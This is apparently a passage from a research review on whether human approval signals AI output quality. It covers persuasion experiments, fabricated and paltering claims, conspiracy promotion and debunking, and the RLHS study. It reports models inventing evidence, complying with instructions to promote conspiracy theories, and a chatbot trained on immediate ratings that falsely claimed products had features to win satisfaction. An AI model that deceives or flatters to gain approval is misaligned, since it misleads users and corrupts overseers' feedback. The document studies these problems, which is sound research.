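Hackenburg and colleagues then checked how accurate the models' claims were. GPT-4o identified every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, although every message in the sample came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

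Accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose.

| Change to the AI persuader | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Reward model choosing replies (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 points |
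| Telling the large Llama to fabricate information | −0.7 pp (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The loss from the reward model was small, and a developer might accept it in exchange for a gain in something else. The GPT-4o update is more troubling because OpenAI was changing a commercial product, not running an experiment in persuasion. Newer models were not reliably more accurate either. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, while GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older, was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

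The instruction to use facts was the most persuasive of the eight, but it also caused some of the largest losses in accuracy. Under other instructions, the March 2025 GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation, and 78% of them were accurate. When told to use facts, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. Taking 10 and 25 as round figures, a listener heard about 16 accurate claims instead of 8 when the model was told to use facts, but also 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

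The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion, because a model that has to supply 25 facts may include some that it learned poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this. Telling the large Llama to fabricate information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all versions of the AI persuader, those that made a larger number of inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

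Neither test is decisive. The order to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, which is a small change. The number of inaccurate claims also tends to rise with the total number of claims, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Anthropic's earlier study is evidence against the by-product account. The Claude models were given four different instructions, and the most persuasive overall was the one that allowed them to make up facts, statistics and sources. The by-product account still seems better supported than the alternative, since it rests on far more data and on conversations as well as single messages.

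The choice between these accounts matters fairly little for approval, because on either one, false claims did not make the models noticeably less persuasive. Training that rewards persuasion would therefore do little to remove false claims, and if it led a system to make more claims, it would probably add more errors too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 percentage points, but 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

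### Against champions and professionals

This suggested that AI might beat expert persuaders, who can't produce facts nearly as fast. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They told the models to persuade with information, since that had worked best, and did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The first three of their four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals.

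The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants to find gifted amateurs, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

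| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, three hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
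| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The debaters' effect was nearly twice that of ordinary people, but AI led on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, below AI's average of 13.9 pp. AI also beat the canvassers at raising money for charity. Its effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers asked again months later.

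Some of the rules favoured AI. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that friends or doctors may do better with people who already trust them. The listeners had volunteered for paid online research, and all the conversations were in writing. Nobody knows whether AI would keep its lead face to face.

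These limits seriously restrict what we can conclude about elections from the experiments. They matter less for AI training, because many raters, like the experiments' participants, are paid to read a stranger's text on a screen.

### Coaching the humans, slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of training. A coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. After training, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily have been chance. When humans and AI were compared only within the same experiment, AI's lead shrank from 6.0 pp to 4.1 pp.

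Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half per reply. The researchers told the AI to write short messages, adjusting the target length from day to day until the average came close to the debaters', and their software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a range of uncertainty from −1.7 to +1.6.

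The slower AI still had the advantage of more exchanges per conversation, averaging 6.4 to the coached debaters' 4.7. It needed those extra turns to achieve the same effect, so AI isn't more persuasive than champions because it is better at choosing what to say in fifty words.

### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues think the handicap worked because it reduced the AI's claim density, their term for the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12.

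The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations, one for each kind of human persuader and version of the AI in the first two experiments. Groups in which persuaders made more claims were more persuasive. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 helped as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as good among the humans alone, so the number of claims seems to explain why some people persuade better than others as well as why AI persuades better than people. After adjusting for it, the researchers could detect no remaining difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

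Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this account. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who talked to the unrestricted version, and reported learning about 12 points less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were also lower, but by only about half as much. These ratings are the study's closest measure of approval of an output, and they were higher when the AI supplied more information.

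Claim density may even explain why GPT-4 did less well in Salvi and colleagues' debates, where, without personal data, it was no more persuasive than its human opponents. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its opponents wrote more than it did.

The close fit describes the averages of 13 groups, and individual listeners vary for many other reasons. When Hackenburg and colleagues did a similar calculation across the many more conditions of the 2025 study, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation, or 75% among commercial models. The researchers also never varied the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI made its messages shorter and later, with fewer factual claims, and any of these changes could have made it less persuasive. A long message that arrives at once, for example, may leave a listener less time to think of objections.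 But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence that the facts mattered and not just the length.

The logarithmic curve doesn't fit the comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed AI well. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of about 1.6, so they must have gone from about 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and should have been much more persuasive on that curve, but it was no more persuasive than the debaters. A champion debater's claim apparently persuaded people more than an AI's, perhaps because the debaters chose their facts better or because something other than facts helped them.

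Researchers also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade people a little, as evidence should. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. If the last explanation is right, a system can win approval for a bad answer by padding it with facts, and raters would have to learn to distrust long lists of facts even though they make an answer look well researched. If people do weigh the claims, more facts should help good answers more than bad ones, provided that raters can tell which facts are true.

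### What listeners failed to notice

Listeners mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. If they had been discounting false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims. In the 2026 experiments it predicted persuasion less well, with an R-squared of 0.75 instead of 0.89. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The correlation between a persuader's inaccuracy and listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in perceived dishonesty.

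People may have noticed a little more than this, because the question was about lying and making things up, and a listener might have doubted a figure without suspecting either. Mistakes in the automated fact-checking would also weaken the measured correlation. But if the checks were as reliable as in 2025, the true correlation can't be strong.

People can resist some false arguments. As a check on its method, Anthropic had Claude 2 write arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes. Readers' opinions barely changed because they already knew the answer. But few people know the relevant statistics on British policy, and the researchers paid participants in the 2026 experiments for their time, not for checking what they heard. A rater who checks a few claims before voting should do better than those participants, but a rater who judges an unfamiliar subject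 by how informative the answer seems may not.

These results would suggest a likelihood ratio not far above 1 if being persuaded counted as approval and the accuracy of a persuader's claims as quality. But the participants were forming opinions about policy, not grading their partner's work, and they heard only one side. Someone who compares two answers can notice where they contradict each other, and may find an error in one because the other has the correct figure.

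The policy questions also had no agreed answers, so researchers can count the false claims but can't tell which changes of mind were good and which were bad. They therefore can't calculate a false approval rate from these experiments.

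## Conspiracy dialogues: does AI persuasion favour the truth?

The policy questions in those experiments had no agreed answers, but most conspiracy theories are false, so a conversation that lowers someone's belief in one usually makes that person more accurate. In the best-known experiments, an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories using claims that were almost all true, which suggested that persuaders have an advantage when they argue for the truth. Two years later, some of the same researchers found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as it could talk them out of them.

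### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50 from the analysis.

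Software randomly assigned 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with the same model. The model had their evidence and their rating, so it could respond to what had convinced each person, and its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40% talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they all rated the same sentence again.

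In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Both are drops of about a fifth from where people started. In the first experiment, the effect was still there two months later, and more than a quarter of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

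These figures come from the original article, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, a public notice that it was examining problems with the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding mistake added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

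The basic finding is therefore probably reliable. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extends it to antisemitic theories, and *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from a separate research group, extends it to theories about health. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that it holds even when people believe they are talking to a human.

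### Did the facts do the work?

If the AI had persuaded people by being patient and friendly, its success would have had little to do with the truth. To find out which features of the conversation mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the GPT-4 dialogue in an experiment with 1,297 people. The effect persisted through most of the changes. In later work, they cite this experiment, along with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, as evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of relevant facts.

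The conversations from 2024 fit that account. The model mostly offered evidence and ordinary explanations for the events, and did little to satisfy the psychological needs that are supposed to keep people attached to conspiracy theories. In an older experiment without AI, *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) found that rational counterarguments reduced conspiracy beliefs among 813 Hungarians, while appeals to empathy with the theories' targets did not. Ridiculing believers also worked, so evidence isn't the only thing that can reduce these beliefs.

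A professional fact-checker also examined 128 claims the AI made in a representative set of the 2024 conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Classic conspiracy theories may be an easy test for the AI because it can draw on decades of published rebuttals, as David Rand, one of the researchers, says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, therefore tested theories about events that had only just happened, namely the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced belief in these theories too, at a time when even the investigators knew little. According to New Atlas, it admitted when there was too little information to draw a conclusion and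 asked people to examine their own reasoning.

The AI in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory, and the theory was nearly always false. The results encouraged the hopeful view that persuasive answers tend to persuade because they are right, but Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they didn't know whether AI would be as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods.

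### Arguing for them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. About half then talked to an AI instructed to argue against the theory, and the rest to an AI instructed to argue for it. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

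Using undecided people made the comparison fair, since believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. The researchers left out a control group because people who chatted about something else in earlier studies hardly changed their beliefs.

| AI system | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change in belief when it argued for it | False claims when arguing for it |
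|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

(A false claim is one that an automated fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100.)

In the first experiment, arguing for the theory shifted belief slightly more than arguing against it. The difference could be chance, since the uncertainty range ran from a one-point advantage for arguing against to a four-point advantage for arguing for. In the second experiment, arguing against had the slightly larger effect. If truth gave the AI an advantage in shifting average belief, it was small.

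Safety training rarely stopped the models from following instructions to promote a conspiracy theory. Standard GPT-4o, with all of OpenAI's safeguards in place, tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to, the same rate as the version without safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 also complied in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. It complied only 21% of the time and usually argued against the theory instead, so people assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy ended up believing it 14 points less. This favoured the truth much more than the listeners' own judgement did. It also shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories, though the other three developers had not.

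### What a demand for accuracy changed

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It was about as persuasive as before when arguing against conspiracy theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell by almost two thirds.

This happened for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model switching sides, but their figures imply that the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

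The arguments may have been weaker because invention matters more for a false conclusion than for a policy proposal. Someone arguing for or against a tax can find plenty of real evidence, which may be why telling Llama to fabricate information didn't help it in the 2025 experiments on policy. Real evidence for chemtrails, the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft, is harder to find. The number of claims doesn't obviously explain the weaker arguments, since the model made about as many relevant factual claims per conversation as before (12.0 against 12.6, averaged over both sides).

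But this can't be the whole explanation. In the first two experiments, even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, it raised belief by about 11 points, nearly its full effect. In the fourth experiment, Gemini 3 Pro told the most falsehoods of any model when promoting conspiracy theories, yet it had the smallest effect of the three models that usually complied. Perhaps the demand for accuracy also made GPT-4o more hesitant, or led it to add context that weakened its case.

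Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and even the truthful version of GPT-4o seems to have done it to some extent. For example, a model arguing that the government secretly controls people's minds today can accurately cite MK Ultra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control. Every claim could pass a fact-check while the conclusion remained false, so checking an answer claim by claim would not reliably protect raters.

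Corrections worked very well. After an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked to another AI that had read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had been before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and the original reduction in belief persisted.

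This suggests that people who hear both sides end up closer to the truth. But the second AI always spoke last, after an explicit warning about the first, and its job was to correct falsehoods rather than argue the opposite case. So the experiment can't show how an honest and a dishonest AI would fare if both had an equal chance to persuade.

### How people rated the AI that misled them

Participants also graded the AI, which is closer to a rater's task than changing their minds about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for their conspiracy theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also found the AI that promoted the theory more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Ratings in the second experiment were much the same.

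If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that about 59% of the time, a random person who heard the misleading arguments would rate them higher than a random person who heard the accurate arguments would rate the accurate ones. If a high rating counted as approval, the likelihood ratio would be below 1, and approval would be a sign that the AI was wrong. The participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the AI that promoted the theory was also agreeing with them. OpenAI's trouble with flattery in 2025 had a similar cause.

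But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the AI hadn't argued its assigned side, the AI that argued against conspiracy theories got the higher overall rating, by 0.23 standard deviations. If both results are right, the last two experiments must have favoured the accurate side by a wide margin. The paper's discussion mentions only the earlier result. Until someone explains the reversal, these ratings are weak evidence either for or against the usefulness of approval.

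### Two places where truth did better

On average, beliefs moved about as far towards the truth as away from it, but large shifts towards the truth were more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If we counted only shifts of that size as approval, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3. A strict standard for approval might therefore preserve information that a lenient one would lose, as it does for Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

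Some of this gap may come from the scale, though. Participants started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

Truth also had an advantage in what people said they would share publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 percentage points. The case for the theory had much less effect. Even Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, which had raised belief by more than 20 points, increased the proportion who would share a supportive post by only about 9 percentage points, which could have been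 due to chance.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, raters may be less careful, since a thumbs-up is usually private and has no consequences for the rater if it turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who has to put her name to a piece of work has more reason to be careful.

### What the choice of sides leaves open

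The 2026 experiments randomly assigned which side the AI argued, so we can be confident that its instructions caused people to move in opposite directions. An AI can therefore be persuasive without having the truth on its side. When a model will argue for whichever side it is told to, a change of mind is mostly evidence of what the model was instructed to argue.

It's less clear whether truth would help if everything else were equal, because the side the AI took almost determined whether its argument was true. An automated check classified 91% of the conspiracy theories as false and only 2% as true. The AI that promoted a theory was therefore usually wrong, but it also agreed with its listeners and told them more that they hadn't heard before. Those two advantages could have hidden a benefit from being right. To find out, researchers would need to have AI argue for and against true conspiracy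 theories as well.

The 2024 experiments included a very small version of this test. Roughly 26 participants (about 1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the AI still had instructions to argue against it. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, a significant difference from the fall for other theories. This is weak evidence that AI persuasion favours the truth, because the true effect could be anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, and the AI may simply have conceded that the conspiracy was real.

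Developers collecting approvals don't usually tell a model to argue for a falsehood. The experiments are evidence about how people respond to good and bad arguments, but the researchers decided how many bad ones there would be, so the results don't show how often an ordinary system argues for something false. When it does, it is often because the model is mistaken. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked because the model could largely distinguish true claims about conspiracy theories from false ones. A model that had learned the wrong fact about ibuprofen could follow the same instruction and still argue persuasively for the wrong answer.

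## Follow-up studies: how long the effect lasts and when to ask the rater

Raters usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, and most persuasion experiments measure opinions just as soon. When researchers followed up with participants later, most of the shift in policy attitudes had faded, but the drop in conspiracy beliefs had not. Asking raters later might therefore reduce some of persuasion's effect on their ratings. However, the best evidence for changing when raters are asked comes from an experiment in which people learned immediately whether the advice was right.

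### How much of the effect remained

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the original effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues (2025 study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| AI on ten British policy proposals (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same ten proposals | 5 to 10 months | 5% (could be zero) |
| GPT-4 Turbo against conspiracy theories (2024 study) | 2 months | nearly all |

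The one-month figures come from the first of the three experiments in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In their 2026 study, they waited much longer. They invited everyone back in September 2026, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the attitude experiments (69%) rated the same policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, so AI was still 1.5 pp more persuasive.

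The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up (published a plan for it before collecting the data), but they reused the statistical models from the main experiments. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to humans, and AI still led under pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't return.

Participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers still had a detectable effect on what people gave.

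If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. But 14% remained in the 2026 study, which suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues. If so, waiting a few weeks would achieve most of what waiting a year would.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. Earlier research found that people hold attitudes less firmly when they adopted them without much thought, and AI's long, rapid messages may leave little time for thinking. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for the humans, but the estimates are imprecise, and AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

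In the first of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues contacted participants after ten days and again after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points on the 100-point scale, and a change of more than about 2.3 points in either direction is unlikely. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original belief, the conversation would still have lowered average belief by 12.7 points. These numbers predate the paper's correction, but Costello and colleagues still report an effect at two months in their summary of the corrected data.

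### Why conspiracy beliefs may have held better

The length of the wait can't explain the difference, because the policy attitudes had lost more than half of their shift after one month, while the conspiracy beliefs had lost almost none after two months.

The amount of thought people put in might explain it. In the conspiracy experiments, people wrote down their own evidence and then read a reply to it. Someone who believes in chemtrails because aircraft trails linger for hours loses a reason for the belief when they learn how ice crystals cause this. In the 2026 policy experiments, participants discussed an assigned issue with an AI that made roughly 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, and most of them probably forgot nearly all of the claims.

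Policy attitudes may also revert because a person who warms to a tax after one conversation still has the same friends, newspaper and party. But a conspiracy theorist presumably still visits the same websites too, which weakens this explanation.

A belief about facts doesn't always last longer than an attitude. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech had American voters read short AI-written articles warning about false election rumours, then a persuasive article promoting one. According to WashU (2026), the warnings lowered confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later. These voters read an article and didn't discuss their own reasons with anyone, which fits the idea that the effects of the debunking conversations lasted because people engaged with them closely. New Atlas reports that the newer experiments on the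 Trump and Kirk shootings suggest one conversation may also make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events, as it would if they had learned something about weighing evidence.

Beliefs may also last longer when they are true, because people keep encountering evidence for them. That would make delayed ratings more informative, but the conspiracy experiments can't test it. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers soon had a second AI correct its falsehoods, for ethical reasons, so nobody saw how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

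### When persuasion grows with time

Some messages become more persuasive over time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and first described it in research on films the American army showed soldiers during the Second World War. It can occur when people have a reason to discount a message and later forget it. Suppose someone reads that a supplement cures insomnia, notices that the seller wrote the article, and dismisses the claim. A month later she may remember the claim but not the seller, and find it more believable than she did at first.

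Psychologists have long argued about how common the effect is. It occurs only when the message would have been convincing without the warning and people forget the warning faster than the message. None of the AI follow-ups was designed to detect it, since none compared a message people had reason to distrust with the same message from a trusted source.

A later judgement isn't necessarily more sober. A rater who notices that an answer reads like a sales pitch has a useful reason to mark it down, but she may have forgotten that reason if she rates the answer a month later.

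### What waiting removes

Waiting before asking the rater can remove persuasive effects that fade quickly, such as the impression left by a long list of facts or the pleasure of a friendly conversation. In the simple model of approval as quality plus persuasiveness plus noise, the correlation between approval and quality is 0.41 when persuasiveness varies twice as much as quality and is unrelated to it. If a delay reduces the effect of persuasiveness to 14% of its original size and changes nothing else, the correlation rises to 0.69, almost as high as it would be without persuasion.

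But a rater also forgets what was good about an answer. If her impression of its quality also shrinks to 14% while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.13, so delay makes approval much less informative than it was on the day. We can't tell from the follow-ups which case is closer to the truth, because Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again but not about the persuader.

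Waiting also doesn't help if a false belief lasts. The rater who accepted the wrong answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril may well still believe it a month later, and if she does, she will approve the answer again. Showing her both answers again would solve the problem of forgetting, but the persuasive one could persuade her again.

### Judging advice after learning the outcome

Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice learns much more about whether the advice was good by using the television than by waiting a month to open it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested what happens when raters learn the outcome before they judge.

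Liang and colleagues argue that the quality of advice lies in its consequences. A rater who judges advice straight away has to predict those consequences, and the advice itself influences her prediction. They call the benefit she expects at that point the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which can work without using what the adviser said. An AI system can raise the foresight value just by making her optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better decision.

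They also prove that ratings approach the ideal as the rater sees more of the consequences. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before. After N steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two outputs is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one point, the maximum error is 9 points with no hindsight, 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 points after 50. The proof assumes that the rater correctly judges what she has seen, apart from random mistakes.

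In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see the features. Buying nothing earns the customer 0 points, and buying a product without the required feature earns −1. Buying a product with it earns the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1 point. Two other tasks work the same way for restaurants and online courses.

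For training, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. In one version, it judged each conversation right after making its choice. In the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues used simulation to avoid the cost and ethical difficulty of exposing real people to bad advice.

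They then trained small Llama models on these judgements. One model trained with immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers lost 0.71 points, so they would have done better to buy nothing. It claimed, for example, that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but customers gained 0.18 points. When the small model itself simulated the outcomes, the simulations were less accurate, but customers still gained 0.12 points.

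A language model supplied all the training feedback, so these results don't show that human raters would have rewarded the same false claims. But Liang and colleagues did test the finished chatbots on 200 people, half for each chatbot. Participants asked about a product, decided whether to buy it and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

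| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Points earned | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random customer of the honest chatbot would give a higher rating than a random customer of the other one 49% of the time before customers learned the outcome and 71% of the time afterwards. Customers didn't wait weeks between the two ratings, so the improvement came entirely from the new information.

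Liang and colleagues also found that customers who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases when the chatbot was trained with hindsight, but they found no significant correlation when it was trained on immediate feedback. With about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but the result is still fairly direct evidence that training a chatbot on immediate ratings can make those ratings less informative.

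Shopping for one checkable feature is an easy case for hindsight, because customers who learn the outcome also learn whether the chatbot told the truth. Even then, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would never have found out.

Simulated outcomes can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, since nothing it says to the customer affects the simulated outcomes. That is right about deception, but the rater can still approve bad advice when the adviser and the simulator share the same mistake. If both had learned that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, the simulated patient would stay healthy and the rater would approve the wrong answer with more confidence than without the simulation. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation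 may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

### The price of real outcomes

Real outcomes don't depend on a model's knowledge, and they can expose failures that an AI system hid at the time. A user who tries to open a program soon discovers that an agent never installed it, even if the log listed it as installed. But collecting ratings after real outcomes is slow, and a developer that waited ten months would often be grading a model it had already replaced.

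A developer that waited to ask would also get fewer ratings. To end up with 10,000 at the 69% return rate of the 2026 follow-up, it would have to start with about 14,600, and that rate came from people used to paid surveys. The missing ratings could also distort the results, because a user who lost money on bad advice may have stopped using the product, or may be unusually keen to complain.

As time passes, it gets harder to tell whether advice caused an outcome. A patient whose blood pressure rises may have followed bad advice, or she may have changed jobs or stopped exercising. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly, and people tend to blame the adviser when it does. In the simple model, suppose hindsight completely removes the effect of persuasiveness on ratings, but luck quadruples the variance of the noise. The correlation between one rating and quality is then 0.45, only slightly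 higher than the 0.41 for an immediate rating distorted by persuasion.

However, averaging over enough people cancels the luck, so the correlation for hindsight ratings approaches 1. For immediate ratings, it never exceeds 0.45 if the same answer persuades everyone equally. A developer with many users who follow similar advice could therefore learn a lot from noisy outcomes, but only if raters know about those outcomes. Someone who takes ibuprofen with lisinopril for a year may damage her kidneys without noticing any symptoms, and she would still give the wrong answer a thumbs-up.

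## Experiments on behaviour: forum awards, donations, petitions and purchases

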